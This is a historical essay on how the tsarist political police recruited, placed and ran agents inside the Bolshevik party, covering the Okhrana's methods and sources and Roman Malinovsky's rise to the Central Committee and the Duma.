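# Police Agents in the Bolshevik Leadership and the Exposure of Secret Organisations to Infiltration

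## The Bolsheviks, the tsarist police and the evidence about them

The Bolsheviks were the wing of the Russian Social Democratic party that seized power in October 1917. For most of the two decades before that, the party worked in secret, and the Russian Empire's political police, nicknamed the Okhrana, hunted its members. The police also paid some members to report on the others. One of these agents, Roman Malinovsky, sat on the Bolshevik Central Committee and led the party's deputies in the Duma, the parliament that Tsar Nicholas II conceded during the revolution of 1905. Few infiltrations of a secret organisation are as well documented, because the revolution of February 1917 gave investigators access to the police's files and to many of the police chiefs.

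### The party and its rivals

A handful of Marxists founded the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party at Minsk in 1898. They wanted to overthrow the tsar's autocracy and then, with the support of industrial workers, achieve socialism. The party's second congress, which met in Brussels and London in the summer of 1903, split over who could be a member. Vladimir Lenin wanted to admit only people who worked personally in one of the party's organisations. Julius Martov would also have admitted people who gave regular help under an organisation's direction. Martov won that vote. Several delegates then walked out, which gave Lenin's supporters a majority, and they used it to choose the party's leading bodies. They took the name Bolsheviks, from the Russian word for majority, and Martov's side became the Mensheviks, from the word for minority.

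The two wings formally reunited in 1906, but Lenin broke with most of the Mensheviks for good at a conference in Prague in January 1912. Lauchlan (2002) notes in *Russian Hide-and-Seek*, a study of the secret police in St Petersburg, that the rank and file did not divide as clearly as the leaders did.

The quarrel over membership reflected Lenin's idea of what is now called a cadre party, a small body of selected, full-time, disciplined members who direct a wider following. In his pamphlet *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin argued that amateurs could not hold out against a professional police force, and that a party working in secret could not elect its officials in the open. The wider following was to come from trade unions, clubs and newspaper readers. The sociologist Selznick (1960) analysed the core party together with the "front" organisations it manipulated in *The organizational weapon*.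 The police have few people to approach in such a party, but each of them is likely to know a good deal.

The Socialist Revolutionaries were the main rivals on the left. Their party, founded in 1901, mixed Marxism with Populism, an older Russian socialism that put its hopes in the peasants. It had a unit for assassinating officials, called the Battle Organisation. According to Lauchlan's *Security Policing in Late Imperial Russia* (2005), the police studied each party at a separate desk and filed its members on cards of a different colour, red for Socialist Revolutionaries and blue for Social Democrats.

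### An illegal party with legal branches

Belonging to the Social Democratic party was a crime both before and after 1905. Under the law, the party was a "criminal society" because it aimed to overthrow the existing order. The historian A. Ya. Avrekh, quoted in *A Charter of Liberties of the Department of Police* (Varfolomeev, 2009), concluded that when the police hired a party member and kept him in place, the state was paying and sheltering someone who was a criminal under its own law.

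The law on speech, association and representation changed in 1905. In the October Manifesto, Nicholas promised civil liberties and an elected Duma with a share in making laws. New press rules ended censorship before publication for most newspapers. An editor could now start a paper by giving notice, though the authorities could fine, seize or close it afterwards. The Bolsheviks opened their daily, *Pravda*, in St Petersburg under these rules in 1912, and reissued it under a slightly different name each time the authorities closed it. The election law gave factory workers a separate vote in choosing electors, so a Social Democrat could win a seat as an individual. Once in the Duma, he could speak from its platform and had some protection from arrest.

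The protection had limits. In June 1907 the prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, dissolved the second Duma, and the government put the Social Democratic deputies on trial. But the protection was still enough for the Bolsheviks to keep a few people in public view while the committees that instructed them stayed underground.

Most of the Bolshevik leaders were abroad, in prison or in exile. Lenin lived abroad from 1900 until 1917, except for about two years around the revolution of 1905, and directed the party by letter and messenger from Geneva, Paris, Austrian Poland and Switzerland. Grigory Zinoviev, his closest assistant, was with him for much of the later period. When investigators questioned Lenin in May 1917, he told them that the Central Committee had few members inside Russia and that one of them, Joseph Stalin, had spent most of the time in prison or exile. Varfolomeev rightly reads this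 as part of Lenin's excuse for having trusted Malinovsky, but it is also a fair description of the party's position.

### The political police

The opposition used the word Okhrana ("security"), usually in the belittling form *okhranka*, for several police bodies, though no office in the Russian Empire had that name. This police system took shape after terrorists killed Tsar Alexander II in March 1881. A security law that August allowed officials to declare a state of emergency in a province and then search, arrest and banish people without going through the courts.

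The Department of Police, part of the Ministry of the Interior, was at the top of the system and had its offices on the Fontanka canal in St Petersburg. From 1898 its Special Section, an office of about 15 intelligence officers, handled secret political work. The city security sections ranked below it and did the watching, recruiting, arresting and questioning. St Petersburg, Moscow and Warsaw had security sections before the other large cities, which got theirs only in 1902. Most of the sections' officers came from the Corps of Gendarmes, a uniformed military police force that drew part of its pay from the War Ministry, and the two kinds of policemen disliked each other.

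The Paris office, or Foreign Agency, opened in 1883. In *Okhrana*, a collection of articles from the CIA's in-house journal, Fischer (1997) calls it a sign of both success and failure, because the police had driven many revolutionaries out of Russia but the exiles had carried on from abroad. France had about 5,000 Russian émigrés by the 1880s, most of them around Paris.

All this was small for an empire of more than 140 million people. Lauchlan puts the St Petersburg section at about 750 people at its height, Moscow at half that, Paris at about 70 and the rest at little more than a thousand, or roughly 2,200 in total. Aleksei Vassiliev, the last director of the Department of Police, said the Okhrana never had more than a thousand men in all of Russia, a statement that the CIA's *Paris Okhrana 1885 1905* repeats. He may have left out informers or detectives. He also had a reputation to defend,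 and a smaller force would seem less tyrannical.

The police had three main sources of information:

- Street watchers, or "external agents", followed suspects and noted whom they met. Their army-issue greatcoats often gave them away.
- Postal clerks in concealed offices, the "Black Cabinets", opened and copied letters. Revolutionaries imagined one in every city. A Soviet historian who searched the archives found seven, with 49 employees between them.
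- Police agents reported from inside the parties. Aleksandr Gerasimov, who ran the St Petersburg section from 1905 to 1909, wrote that without them a political police chief was blind.

### Four kinds of people

The vocabulary of the time is misleading. The police called both their watchers and their informers "agents", while the revolutionaries called the watchers "spies" and every informer a "provocateur". Four terms need to be distinguished.

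A *police agent* is a member or close associate of a party who secretly reports on it to the police. Miron Chernomazov, an editor of *Pravda*, was one. The *case officer* is the policeman who recruits, meets, pays and protects him. Lieutenant-Colonel Georgy Sudeikin, who built up the system in the early 1880s, was case officer to Sergei Degaev of the People's Will, the group that had killed Alexander II. Degaev then became a *double agent*, someone who pretends to serve one side while serving the other. He returned to his comrades and in 1883 directed the gang that shot Sudeikin and beat him to death.

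An *agent provocateur*, in the strict sense, is a police agent who incites others to crime. The usual example is Evno Azef, who rose to the head of the Socialist Revolutionaries' Battle Organisation while on the police payroll. Lauchlan reports an allegation that he masterminded 28 attacks on officials. Azef's case also shows how much the label depends on who applies it. After revolutionaries exposed him, Stolypin told the Duma that Azef was an ordinary police agent and could have had no part in the murder of the interior minister Vyacheslav Plehve, according to a cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *The Government and Terrorists* (1909). The Spectator (1909) reports that Stolypin also promised that his government would never use provocation. Other writers class Azef as a double agent because he alternately served the police and the terrorists.

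The police chiefs repeated Stolypin's position in 1917. Vladimir Dzhunkovsky, a former deputy interior minister, said that having agents in a revolutionary society was espionage and became provocation only if they took part in crimes. In a secret instruction, the police told agents not to cross the "very fine line" between the two, but did not explain how. Varfolomeev concludes from the chiefs' testimony that they had left the boundary vague on purpose, to give each agent some leeway. This conclusion goes a little further than the testimony requires, because an active member of an illegal party broke the law whatever he did. The strict definition is still worth keeping, because most of the police agents in the Bolshevik party reported on plans that other people had made.

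### Dates

Russia used the Julian calendar, or Old Style, until 1918, when the Soviet government switched to the Western calendar by making 14 February the day after 31 January. The Julian calendar ran 12 days behind the Western one in the nineteenth century and 13 in the twentieth, which can mislead anyone comparing Russian and foreign sources. Stolypin spoke on Azef on 11 February 1909 by the Russian calendar, and the New Zealand paper that printed the cable on 27 February did so three days later, although the dates appear to be 16 days apart. Russian dates before the change are Old Style here, with the Western date in brackets where the exact day matters.

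| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 (13) March 1881 | The People's Will kills Alexander II; the security law follows in August |
| 1883 | The Paris office opens; Degaev's group kills Sudeikin |
| 1898 | Marxists found the Social Democratic party; the Department of Police sets up its Special Section |
| 1901–1902 | The Socialist Revolutionary party forms; security sections spread to the other large cities |
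| 1903 | The Social Democrats split into Bolsheviks and Mensheviks |
| 17 (30) October 1905 | Nicholas II issues the October Manifesto |
| 1906 | The first Duma meets |
| 3 (16) June 1907 | Stolypin dissolves the second Duma |
| Winter 1908–1909 | Revolutionaries expose Azef |
| 1912 | The Prague conference elects a Bolshevik Central Committee; *Pravda* opens; Malinovsky enters the fourth Duma |
| 1914 | Malinovsky resigns his seat in May; the authorities close *Pravda* in July; war begins |
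| 27 February (12 March) 1917 | Revolution in Petrograd (St Petersburg's wartime name) ends tsarist rule |
| 25 October (7 November) 1917 | The Bolsheviks take power |
| 1918 | Russia changes its calendar; a Soviet court has Malinovsky shot |

### The evidence and how it misleads

The best evidence is the police's own records, but a large part of them is missing. During the February Revolution, crowds burned police offices and their files, perhaps with the help of a few former policemen who had something to hide. According to Lauchlan, 51,326 files survive from the Moscow security section, whose archive was mostly undamaged, but only 6,058 survive from the St Petersburg section, which had about twice the staff. If the number of files was proportional to staff, roughly 19 of every 20 St Petersburg files are gone, including records from the city where *Pravda* was published and the Duma deputies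 sat. The Special Section's files at headquarters survived almost whole and fill some of the gap, because the city sections reported there.

Other gaps are deliberate. The Moscow staff selected files on secret agents for destruction, and two police chiefs, Gerasimov and Pyotr Rachkovsky, took their most sensitive papers with them when they left office. The number of known police agents is therefore a minimum.

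The Soviet authorities closed the Russian archives in the 1920s, and historians got proper access to the surviving records only in the early 1990s. According to Keystone-SDA, Vasily Maklakov, the last pre-Bolshevik ambassador to France, signed a statement that he had burned the Paris files, but secretly shipped them to California in 16 packing cases. The Hoover Institution's *Collecting the Ephemeral* reports that its library kept the crates sealed until 1957, after his death. For some thirty years, therefore, anyone writing about the police abroad had no access to the main archive, and the record included a false statement that it no longer existed.

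Surviving police files are not always truthful. Officers wrote for superiors who could promote them, and Lauchlan finds that the wish to please patrons sometimes distorted their reports. The police also liked to seem bigger than they were. In March 1911 Sergei Vissarionov, vice-director of the Department of Police, sent the security sections a circular welcoming the "psychological pressure" and mutual mistrust that their reputation spread among revolutionaries. The revolutionaries exaggerated too, because a powerful enemy made their struggle seem more heroic. Early opponents put the number of informers at up to 40,000, but investigators in 1917 found about 600. Rumour had it that ten of the thirteen Bolshevik delegates at Prague were informers, but other accounts count eighteen people at the conference, which casts doubt on the rumour.

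The second body of evidence is testimony. In March 1917 the Provisional Government, which had replaced the tsar, set up an Extraordinary Commission of Inquiry under the lawyer Nikolai Muravyov to investigate crimes by the old regime's officials. It questioned more than 30 people about Malinovsky alone. The police chiefs among them, several of whom were under arrest, had good reason to play down their actions. Stepan Beletsky, who had directed the Department of Police during Malinovsky's rise, first insisted that he and his colleagues had fought provocation as hard as they could. He later conceded that the department had allowed and encouraged it. Vissarionov could not remember the case of Yekaterina Shornikova, a police agent whom the department had hidden from a court investigator, until questioning forced some admissions from him. Such testimony is most reliable where the witness admits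 something against himself or a document from before 1917 supports him.

The commission had its own leanings. Muravyov had defended political prisoners and thought of revolutionaries as good-natured, trusting people whom the police had led astray. Soviet writers later accused him of the opposite bias, saying he used Malinovsky's case to link the whole Bolshevik party to the police. Varfolomeev rejects the charge and points out that Muravyov opposed Lenin's arrest in July 1917, when much of his staff was demanding it.

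The third body of evidence is Bolshevik testimony and memoirs, which reflect throughout the need to protect the party. Lenin told the commission that the party had gained more from Malinovsky than the police could have. This was convenient for Lenin to believe, since he had promoted Malinovsky. Colonel S. A. Korenev, who served on the commission's staff, may be the best witness on whether Lenin had known the truth earlier. He despised Lenin, but the questioning persuaded him that Lenin was honest in denying any link with the police. Lauchlan, writing almost ninety years later, thinks Lenin may well have known and tolerated it because Malinovsky was so useful.

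Under Soviet rule, people accused their political enemies of having worked for the tsarist police. Prosecutors in the 1930s added this to the charges against Zinoviev and many others, and opponents of the regime later made the same accusation against Stalin, citing a letter that is probably a forgery. Such accusations prove little unless a police record from before the revolution supports them.

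## How the police recruited, placed and ran agents

The police had written rules for handling agents. According to Lauchlan, the main set dates from 10 February 1907, when Stolypin was both prime minister and interior minister, and the police distributed a revised version in February 1911. The drafters described agents inside the parties as "the only absolutely reliable means" of keeping an investigating office informed.

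The revolutionary writer Victor Serge, in *What everyone should know about repression*, printed long extracts from a Directive on the Secret Service, a 27-page booklet from the captured police files. The booklet covers the same subjects as the 1907 rules and is probably a copy of them or of the 1911 revision. But Serge doesn't date it, and his extracts don't include the passages that Lauchlan quotes, so it may be a different text from the one Lauchlan quotes.

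### Three grades of informer

Police headquarters graded informers by their access to the revolutionary underground. The lowest grade, the piece-worker (*shtuchnik*), occasionally sold scraps of information. An auxiliary agent had contacts in the underground but no access to a party's inner workings. The highest grade, the secret collaborator (*sekretnyi sotrudnik*), had to belong to a revolutionary organisation or, in exceptional cases, be in close touch with its serious members. Most informers were in the lower grades. Shortly before the First World War, the gendarme offices around St Petersburg had up to 244 informers, and Lauchlan found that only a fifth were secret collaborators.

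Some agents outside the revolutionary groups learned as much as members did. Anna Serebryakova reported to the Moscow security section for 25 years without becoming a regular member of any group, but she knew the leaders of many of them and let them meet in her home. Kronenbitter's *The Okhrana's Female Agents*, a study based mainly on the Paris office's files, quotes a 1911 police memorandum that held her up as a model.

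### Choosing a candidate

The directive called for officers to recruit constantly, even where the prospects looked poor. It listed as targets revolutionaries who had a weak character, a grievance against the party or no money, and people who had escaped from exile or been sentenced to it. The officer was to study a candidate's weak points, partly by talking to friends and relatives. He did not have to change anyone's politics. According to the directive, some revolutionaries would keep their convictions but sell information because they were poor. Serge wondered whether such people had existed.

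People like these were the most likely to agree, but many made bad agents. The best evidence comes from Vologda, a northern province to which the government sent political exiles. Konovalov (2019), in *Секретная агентура провинциальных губернских жандармских управлений в начале XX в*, used the local gendarme files to trace 132 informers of all grades between 1908 and 1914. One of them, the exile Stepan Kononenko, demanded a raise from 18 roubles a month to 30. The colonel in charge offered a raise of two roubles, arguing that a workman living above his means would attract attention. Kononenko then turned up drunk at his case officer's home, shouted at him, and lost his post the next day. Another informer, Aleksandra Timofeeva, was supposed to report on her lover in the Vologda prison but hid his escape plan, which the gendarmes discovered at the last moment.

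Officers also had a career interest in having many agents. In October 1912 the Department of Police told them that it would judge them by whether they had agents, and that those without any might lose their posts. Some of the agents on the Vologda lists were of very little use. One man stayed on the list for almost six months because an officer had once questioned him and paid him 5 roubles. Another was a 50-year-old retired sergeant who knew hardly any exiles.

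An inspector who visited Vologda in late 1907 found that the police there had no secret agents. The colonel at the time explained that the exiles were too close-knit and secretive for anyone to recruit among them. Within about four years, his successors had placed informers throughout the same community. The exiles had seemed secure because the police had hardly tried to infiltrate them.

### Arrest and bargain

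Under the directive, an officer who had a candidate in mind and some grounds for a charge was to arrest the candidate's whole group. The arrest gave the officer a hold over the candidate, whom he could later release without causing surprise by freeing several others at the same time. Lauchlan finds that the police recruited virtually all their high-level agents after an arrest, although the Department of Police told a newspaper in 1909 that its agents were all undercover policemen.

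The officer then questioned the candidate alone, and was to play on quarrels between groups, other members' mistakes and anything that had hurt the prisoner's pride. Sergei Zubatov of the Moscow section, the acknowledged master of this, had come to the police from the revolutionary underground. He taught that recruitment was a kind of intellectual and psychological seduction, and he conducted it in his office, over tea from the samovar, instead of in a cell. In practice, according to Lauchlan, officers fitted the treatment to the person. They combined solitary confinement and sympathy with threats of prison, exile or execution, and offered money or the chance to serve a good cause again.

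According to the gendarme officer Aleksandr Spiridovich, agents who came to believe in the work were the best but also the rarest. Few officers had Zubatov's gift, and some used cruder means. Polish newspapers accused the Warsaw section of beating prisoners, and a former police official later confirmed that it had done so to extract statements between 1906 and 1909. Kaczyńska and Drewniak (1992), in *Ochrana*, warn that policemen's memoirs leave out violence, threats and blackmail, so even Zubatov may have been less gentle than his colleagues made him sound.

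The police could blackmail people into working as agents without first arresting them, as they did with Yulia Serova. She was the wife of a Social Democratic Duma deputy and did clerical work for the party. By Kronenbitter's account, she wrote to the police in March 1905 and offered, for 1,000 roubles, to reveal where the party's committee met. They paid her 500, took a signed receipt and arrested the committee. When she wanted to stop, a case officer pointed out that her husband, or the people she had sent to prison, might learn about the receipt, and she agreed to go on. In September 1907 she signed a regular contract at 25 roubles a month, and her pay later rose to 150.

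Serge summarises the police's own list of her results. Using her information, they arrested Aleksei Rykov and Lev Kamenev, both later Soviet leaders, in April 1908 and the whole St Petersburg committee in March 1909. In the spring of 1910 her husband caught her copying his notes of a meeting, threw her out and announced in a newspaper that he no longer considered her his wife. The police dropped her four days after the notice, but sent her 1,531 roubles over 1911 and 1912 in answer to her desperate letters, probably in part to keep her quiet.

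### Release without suspicion

A revolutionary who came home from prison too soon was an obvious suspect. The directive therefore instructed officers not to free or arrest an agent unless they could do the same to other members of equal importance. It also advised against staging escapes, because they drew attention.

Officers did not always follow this advice. One head of the Special Section, Eremin, specialised in arranging prison breaks for new recruits without telling the prison authorities. Lauchlan thinks this was workable because prisons were so badly guarded that real escapes were common. The case of Ryss, a leader of the Maximalists, a terrorist group, shows the risk. Lauchlan writes that his escape was so convincing that a court sentenced the prison guards to hard labour. In Serge's version, those sentenced to hard labour were two police officers who had arranged the escape. According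 to Serge, Ryss was deceiving the police and had become an agent only to serve his group.

Sending an arrested agent into exile with his comrades before freeing him was slower than staging an immediate escape, but safer. Kronenbitter's *Okhrana Agent Dolin* describes the career of Ventsion Dolin, who reported on Jewish socialists and later on anarchists. In 1909 the Odessa police used his information to arrest the city's entire anarchist underground, and arrested him with the rest. His case officer promised him an escape with other prisoners, but the head of the branch decided this would look too suspicious and sent Dolin into exile in the far north with his comrades. About four months later he "escaped" with 500 roubles and a false passport from the police.

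### Meetings and reports

An agent could never visit a police office. He met his case officer in a flat rented for the purpose, which had several rooms with no doors between them so that two visitors would not see each other. The tenant had to have a government job, receive no private guests and check that the stairs were empty before anyone left. Nobody was to sit near a window or a mirror. Letters had to be in disguised handwriting and invisible ink, and the agent was to burn any he received. Only the head of the office and the case officer were to know the agent's true name. A case officer typically looked after about ten agents.

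These rules protected agents well against other revolutionaries but less well against the police's own staff. Kronenbitter's *Paris Okhrana* describes how case officers abroad edited each report, destroyed the original and marked the copy with a code word for its source. The Paris chief, Aleksandr Krassilnikov, suspected a leak at headquarters, so he removed even the code word before sending reports to St Petersburg. His own office had a leak too. In 1914 he concluded that his deputy, Boris Sushkov, had been giving agents' names to Vladimir Burtsev, an émigré journalist who made a career of exposing police agents. Sushkov sometimes acted as a case officer himself, so editing the reports could not keep the names from him.

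### Several agents in each group

Under the directive, every organisation was to have several agents, none of whom knew what the others reported. Officers could then compare accounts and keep track of the group even if one agent left or lied. They could also learn about the agents. In Dolin's early years, another agent watched him lose heavily at dice and heard his comrades wonder where the money came from. Neither man knew that the other worked for the police. Some of Dolin's associates had just been arrested, so his case officer dismissed him temporarily before the gossip could turn into an accusation.

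Police offices sometimes kept their agents secret from one another. One of the best-paid informers in Vologda, Nikolai Pechkovsky, was also working for the Moscow section. His employers found out in January 1911, when the Moscow police opened a letter he had written to his wife and asked Vologda to identify the author.

Even when a local group was full of agents, the police could miss an outsider. In April 1911 Lidia Rudneva, a Socialist Revolutionary, arrived in Vologda from abroad, shot and wounded a prison inspector in the town theatre and left by train. The gendarmes had heard of a planned attack and had given the inspector a guard. But Rudneva had no contact with the local party, so their informers there could not identify her, and their colonel lost his post.

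### Promotion by arrest

If an agent held only a minor position, the police could advance him by arresting the people above him. The directive openly describes this as a method. The police wanted to arrest the leaders anyway, and the agent moved up to a position where he could see more. A party that was losing people quickly also had less time to vet their replacements.

Because this method gave agents a say in whom the police arrested, an ambitious agent could use the police against his rivals. Kronenbitter writes that Azef often did. Schleifmann argues in *The Internal Agency* (1983) that the police gave agents' slanted reports more weight than any other evidence, and so did not always concentrate their forces where the revolutionary movement was strongest.

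The final step was the round-up. Officers had instructions to wait until an organisation was at its most active and then destroy its centre, without letting minor operations distract them. The police made the arrests simultaneously where they could, so that nobody had time to burn papers. Beforehand, the case officer was to ask his agents which people to leave free, because an agent who was the only one to escape arrest would be of no further use. If an agent's comrades already suspected him, the police could arrest him too. They did this with Nikolai Veretsky, a student who informed on the Social Democrats. He spent three months in custody and then had himself sent abroad to restore his reputation.

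After every round-up, the survivors still knew that someone had talked, and an agent's risk of exposure grew with each year he served. In January 1909 the Vologda gendarmes broke up groups of exiles in the town of Nikolsk on the word of one informer. They acted so clumsily that the exiles suspected him, and he stopped reporting.

### Agents and crime

The police forbade agents to take part in revolutionary crimes, but an agent who did nothing for the party would learn nothing and might lose his place in it. Colonel Mikhail von Kotten, head of the St Petersburg section, once warned the Vologda office that a hot-tempered informer might slip into "provocation" without close supervision. Konovalov dismisses the warning as a bureaucrat covering himself, and asks what use an agent would be if he constantly avoided anti-government activity. The directive left this problem to the case officer, whose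 consent an agent needed for any important mission.

The Social Democrats' illegal work was mostly printing, smuggling and attending meetings, so a case officer could let an agent take part without much risk to anyone's life. Letting an agent take part in terrorist work put lives in danger. According to Kronenbitter, the Socialist Revolutionaries tested members they suspected by ordering them to carry out an attack, which police rules prohibited agents from doing.

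Zinaida Zhuchenko faced this problem. She was an official's daughter who had volunteered for police work in the 1890s because she hated the revolutionaries, and she rose to direct the Socialist Revolutionaries' terrorism in Moscow. In Lauchlan's account, she told von Kotten, then her case officer, in January 1906 that her group was going to kill Pavel Kurlov, the governor of Minsk. He asked for the bomb, made it harmless and gave it back to her. The bomb hit Kurlov on the head and wounded him slightly. The police caught the man who had thrown it, and he was tried and hanged.

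Kronenbitter places the attack in 1905, names a different officer and says Zhuchenko agreed to throw the bomb herself. Lauchlan's version is probably better, because he cites Gerasimov's 1917 testimony, while Kronenbitter relied on published histories for events inside Russia. Lauchlan and Kronenbitter agree that the police disarmed the bomb and let the attack go ahead.

The trick saved Kurlov's life and Zhuchenko's position, but a man died for an attack the police could have stopped. The trick also helped to end her career. Kurlov did not know she had saved him, and his inquiries led to her name. To quiet him, the police had to tell more officials who she was. One of them, Leonid Menshchikov, later went over to the revolutionaries and betrayed her.

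### Agents who turned on their case officers

A case officer was in most danger when he met privately with an agent who had changed his mind or had never been sincere. Sudeikin was an early victim. He had used Degaev's information to cripple the People's Will in the capital, until Degaev's comrades discovered that Degaev was an informer and made him redeem himself by organising Sudeikin's murder. Degaev's gang killed Sudeikin on 16 December 1883.

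Colonel Karpov took over the St Petersburg section from Gerasimov in 1909 and was killed the same year by Petrov, a Socialist Revolutionary who had set out to join the police in order to fight them. Serge relates that Petrov offered his services from prison and was refused. He then pretended to be mad so that he would be moved somewhere easier to escape from, got away and offered himself again. Once inside, he realised that he was betraying his comrades in spite of himself, and he killed Karpov. Moses Ripps, whom von Kotten had hired in Moscow, was working for the revolutionaries and tried to kill von Kotten. The French authorities put Ripps on trial, and the publicity ended von Kotten's usefulness abroad.

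Serge thought it almost impossible for a revolutionary to fool the police in this way, because even a trusted agent met only one or two policemen and learned nothing from them. He was right about the police's files, but an agent who wanted to kill his case officer needed to know only where they would meet. Lauchlan argues that the police could have prevented the murders of Sudeikin, Karpov, Plehve and Stolypin by using their street watchers to check on their own agents. That might have worked, but every revolutionary could recognise the watchers by their coats, so it would also have put honest agents in danger.

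### What the police paid

Serge says informers were usually paid 3 to 200 roubles a month, at a time when a student could live comfortably on 25 and a street watcher earned 50. Most informers were near the bottom of that range. In Vologda many received 5 to 15 roubles at a time for specific information, and only a few earned 30 to 60 a month. A factory worker whose file Serge read got 10. Dolin earned 100 in his first years and received a bonus of 500 for the capture of a single terrorist. Zhuchenko earned 500 a month by 1906, far above the usual range.

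Headquarters preferred regular salaries, which gave agents less reason to invent news. When the head of the St Petersburg section inspected Vologda in June 1911, he criticised the gendarmes there for paying for each item of information, and wanted them to pay only casual sources and beginners that way. A salary could also expose an agent. Serova's spending had started gossip before her husband caught her.

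### How many there were

Serge estimates that between 35,000 and 40,000 people served the police over twenty years, and he reports a card index of agents with more than 35,000 names. The historian Zinaida Peregudova arrived at about 10,000 for the period from 1880 to 1917. She used card indexes in the Russian state archive and lists of 9,777 names that the Soviet secret police compiled in the 1920s. About a fifth of her 10,000 worked among the Social Democrats at some time. Lauchlan adds that there were never more than 2,000 informers at once.

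The police budget was too small to employ 35,000 informers at the same time. In 1914 the police set aside about 550,000 roubles for informers across the empire. That would have paid 2,000 people about 23 roubles a month each, which fits the known rates of pay, but 35,000 people would have received only 1.30 roubles a month each, less than half the lowest wage Serge mentions.

Serge's figure is less absurd as a running total. The Vologda gendarmes recruited 41 informers in 1909 and 1910 to keep 13 to 15 at work, and most lasted no more than a year. Konovalov also describes Peregudova's total as a count of secret collaborators, the highest grade, so a list of everyone who ever sold the police information could be several times longer. But turnover in Vologda was unusually fast, because about half the informers were exiles who left when their sentences ended. The same person could also appear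 under several code names, and Serge does not explain whom his card index covered. The best figures are about 10,000 for the whole period and fewer than 2,000 at any one time. The second is more useful for judging how exposed a party was.

The local counts come closer to a measure of penetration:

| Place and date | Number | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg, 1905–1909 | Just under 200 | Agents at one time, by Gerasimov's estimate |
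| Moscow, 6 April 1912 | 55 | Agents at work that day |
| Paris, at the peak | 22 | Agents at one time: 12 among Socialist Revolutionaries, 5 among Social Democrats, 5 among anarchists |
| Vologda, 1908–1914 | 132 | Informers of every grade over seven years |

Paris is the only place for which both the number of agents and the size of the party are known. Lauchlan reports that 14 of the 140 Socialist Revolutionaries registered there between 1910 and 1914 were police agents.

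The Moscow figure comes from an inspection. Headquarters sent inspectors to check that its officers had not invented agents to pocket the pay. Vissarionov inspected Moscow from 1 to 22 April 1912 and wrote a note on each agent under his code name. He found 20 among the Social Democrats, 17 among the Socialist Revolutionaries, 11 among students, 3 among anarchists and 4 in charities, learned societies and local government. Lauchlan gives a higher number for Moscow, 147 agents, of whom 52 were Social Democrats, but adds that only 15 to 18 of the 52 were active at any one time. Social Democrats make up a little over a third of both counts, so the 147 is probably a total for several years.

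Vissarionov was pleased to find that agents had reached the Bolshevik Central Committee and that the party had given one of them the job of smuggling its literature into Russia. His notes also describe Malinovsky, under the code name "Tailor", as an intelligent and very well-informed wood-turner who was paid 100 roubles a month, had attended the Prague conference and was going to stand for the Duma.

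## How Malinovsky rose to the Central Committee and the Duma

Roman Malinovsky, code-named "Tailor" (*Portnoi* in Russian), had been on the Moscow section's payroll for about two years when Vissarionov inspected it in April 1912. By then he had also been on the Bolshevik Central Committee for three months, and by the end of that year he led the party's deputies in the Duma as well. Lenin and the police both wanted him there, and both helped him get there.

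Badayev, one of the deputies Malinovsky deceived, gives the fullest account in *The Bolsheviks in the Tsarist Duma*. He loathed Malinovsky and wrote as a loyal Bolshevik, but took much of his information from police files and the police chiefs' testimony.

### A union secretary with a prison record

Malinovsky came from a Polish Catholic peasant family in the province of Plotsk and lost his parents early. According to Spartacus Educational's *Roman Malinovsky*, which collects extracts from historians and witnesses, he was in prison from 1899 to 1902 for his third offence, robbery with breaking and entering. He then joined the Izmailovsky Guards, apparently by posing as a cousin of the same name. By 1906 he was working a lathe in a St Petersburg factory, and until 1909 he was secretary of the city's Metalworkers' Union, then one of the biggest unions. He leaned towards the Mensheviks at first,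 because they thought unions should run themselves, and he kept up relations with both Mensheviks and Bolsheviks for years.

The police arrested Malinovsky in November 1909, released him in January 1910 and expelled him from the capital. He moved to Moscow, where the security section recruited him as an agent. The historian Bertram Wolfe, whom Spartacus Educational quotes, dates his recruitment to March 1910, but the same page elsewhere dates it to an arrest in May.

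Badayev also places the recruitment after an arrest and writes that Malinovsky offered his services. At his trial in 1918, Malinovsky said the police had forced him by threatening to reveal his criminal past. He admitted that he had felt no repugnance at an earlier proposal and had turned it down only because he did not see how he could play a double role. Officers usually combined threats with offers, so the two versions could well describe the same conversation.

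Malinovsky had probably sold information before that. Wolfe writes that in March 1910 he stopped being a "piece-worker", the lowest grade of informer, and began to draw a salary. Wolfe also thinks Malinovsky caused his own arrest in November 1909 by telling the police about a secret meeting of workers' delegates to a congress on alcoholism, then attending it and letting them arrest him with everyone else. Badayev also saw "some grounds" for believing that Malinovsky had earlier dealings with the police.

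The evidence that Malinovsky had already informed on soldiers and officers in the Guards is weaker. The claim comes from a much later book about Stalin, and Badayev, who had good reason to use it, leaves it out. Malinovsky's five arrests as a trade unionist prove little either way, because police who raided a meeting arrested everyone they found.

If Wolfe is right, Malinovsky was already selling information when he built the union record that later recommended him to the party.

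### Moscow and a new assignment

The Moscow section paid him 50 roubles a month at first, plus expenses, on top of his wages as a metal-turner. (Vissarionov's note lists him as a wood-turner.) He went to every meeting, club and union he could. He gave the police the real and assumed names of people living on false papers, the names of leading committees' members, and the addresses where the party stored its literature. Badayev blames him for the arrests of the Central Committee members inside Russia, a new Bolshevik centre in Tula, and a Moscow group of "conciliators", Bolsheviks who wanted to make peace with the Mensheviks.

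To protect Malinovsky from suspicion, the police would arrest him with the others at a meeting and free him after a few days. Sometimes they freed everybody, then rearrested all the others over the next couple of weeks.

In 1911 Stepan Beletsky, then deputy director of the Department of Police and soon its director, reassigned Malinovsky to come out openly as a Bolshevik and get as close to Lenin as he could. Beletsky later testified that he stopped requiring Malinovsky to betray particular people and meetings, because comrades might trace the arrests to him, but still required him to report on them. Beletsky could do without these betrayals because he had other agents in Moscow. By Wolfe's account, a police agent named Kukushkin had just taken over the Bolsheviks' organisation there, and three more agents, Romanov, Poskrebukhin and Marakushev, were helping him.

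### The Prague Conference

Lenin called the conference of January 1912 to rebuild the party without most of the Mensheviks. He chose Prague partly because it had no Russian colony. Zinoviev (1989) recalled how carefully the delegates travelled in his 1933 memoir, *Souvenirs sur la Conférence de Prague*. He and Lenin left Paris separately and told almost nobody in the Bolshevik group there. Zinoviev took a roundabout route through Toulon and bought tickets only to towns along the way. He had forgotten that Toulon was a naval fortress, and a military guard stopped him and his companion on a bridge and asked for their passports.

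These precautions worked against two police agents. Lenin trusted Yakov Zhitomirsky, a member of the Paris group, but followed his rule of telling as few people as possible with him too. Zhitomirsky seems not to have known where or when the conference would meet.

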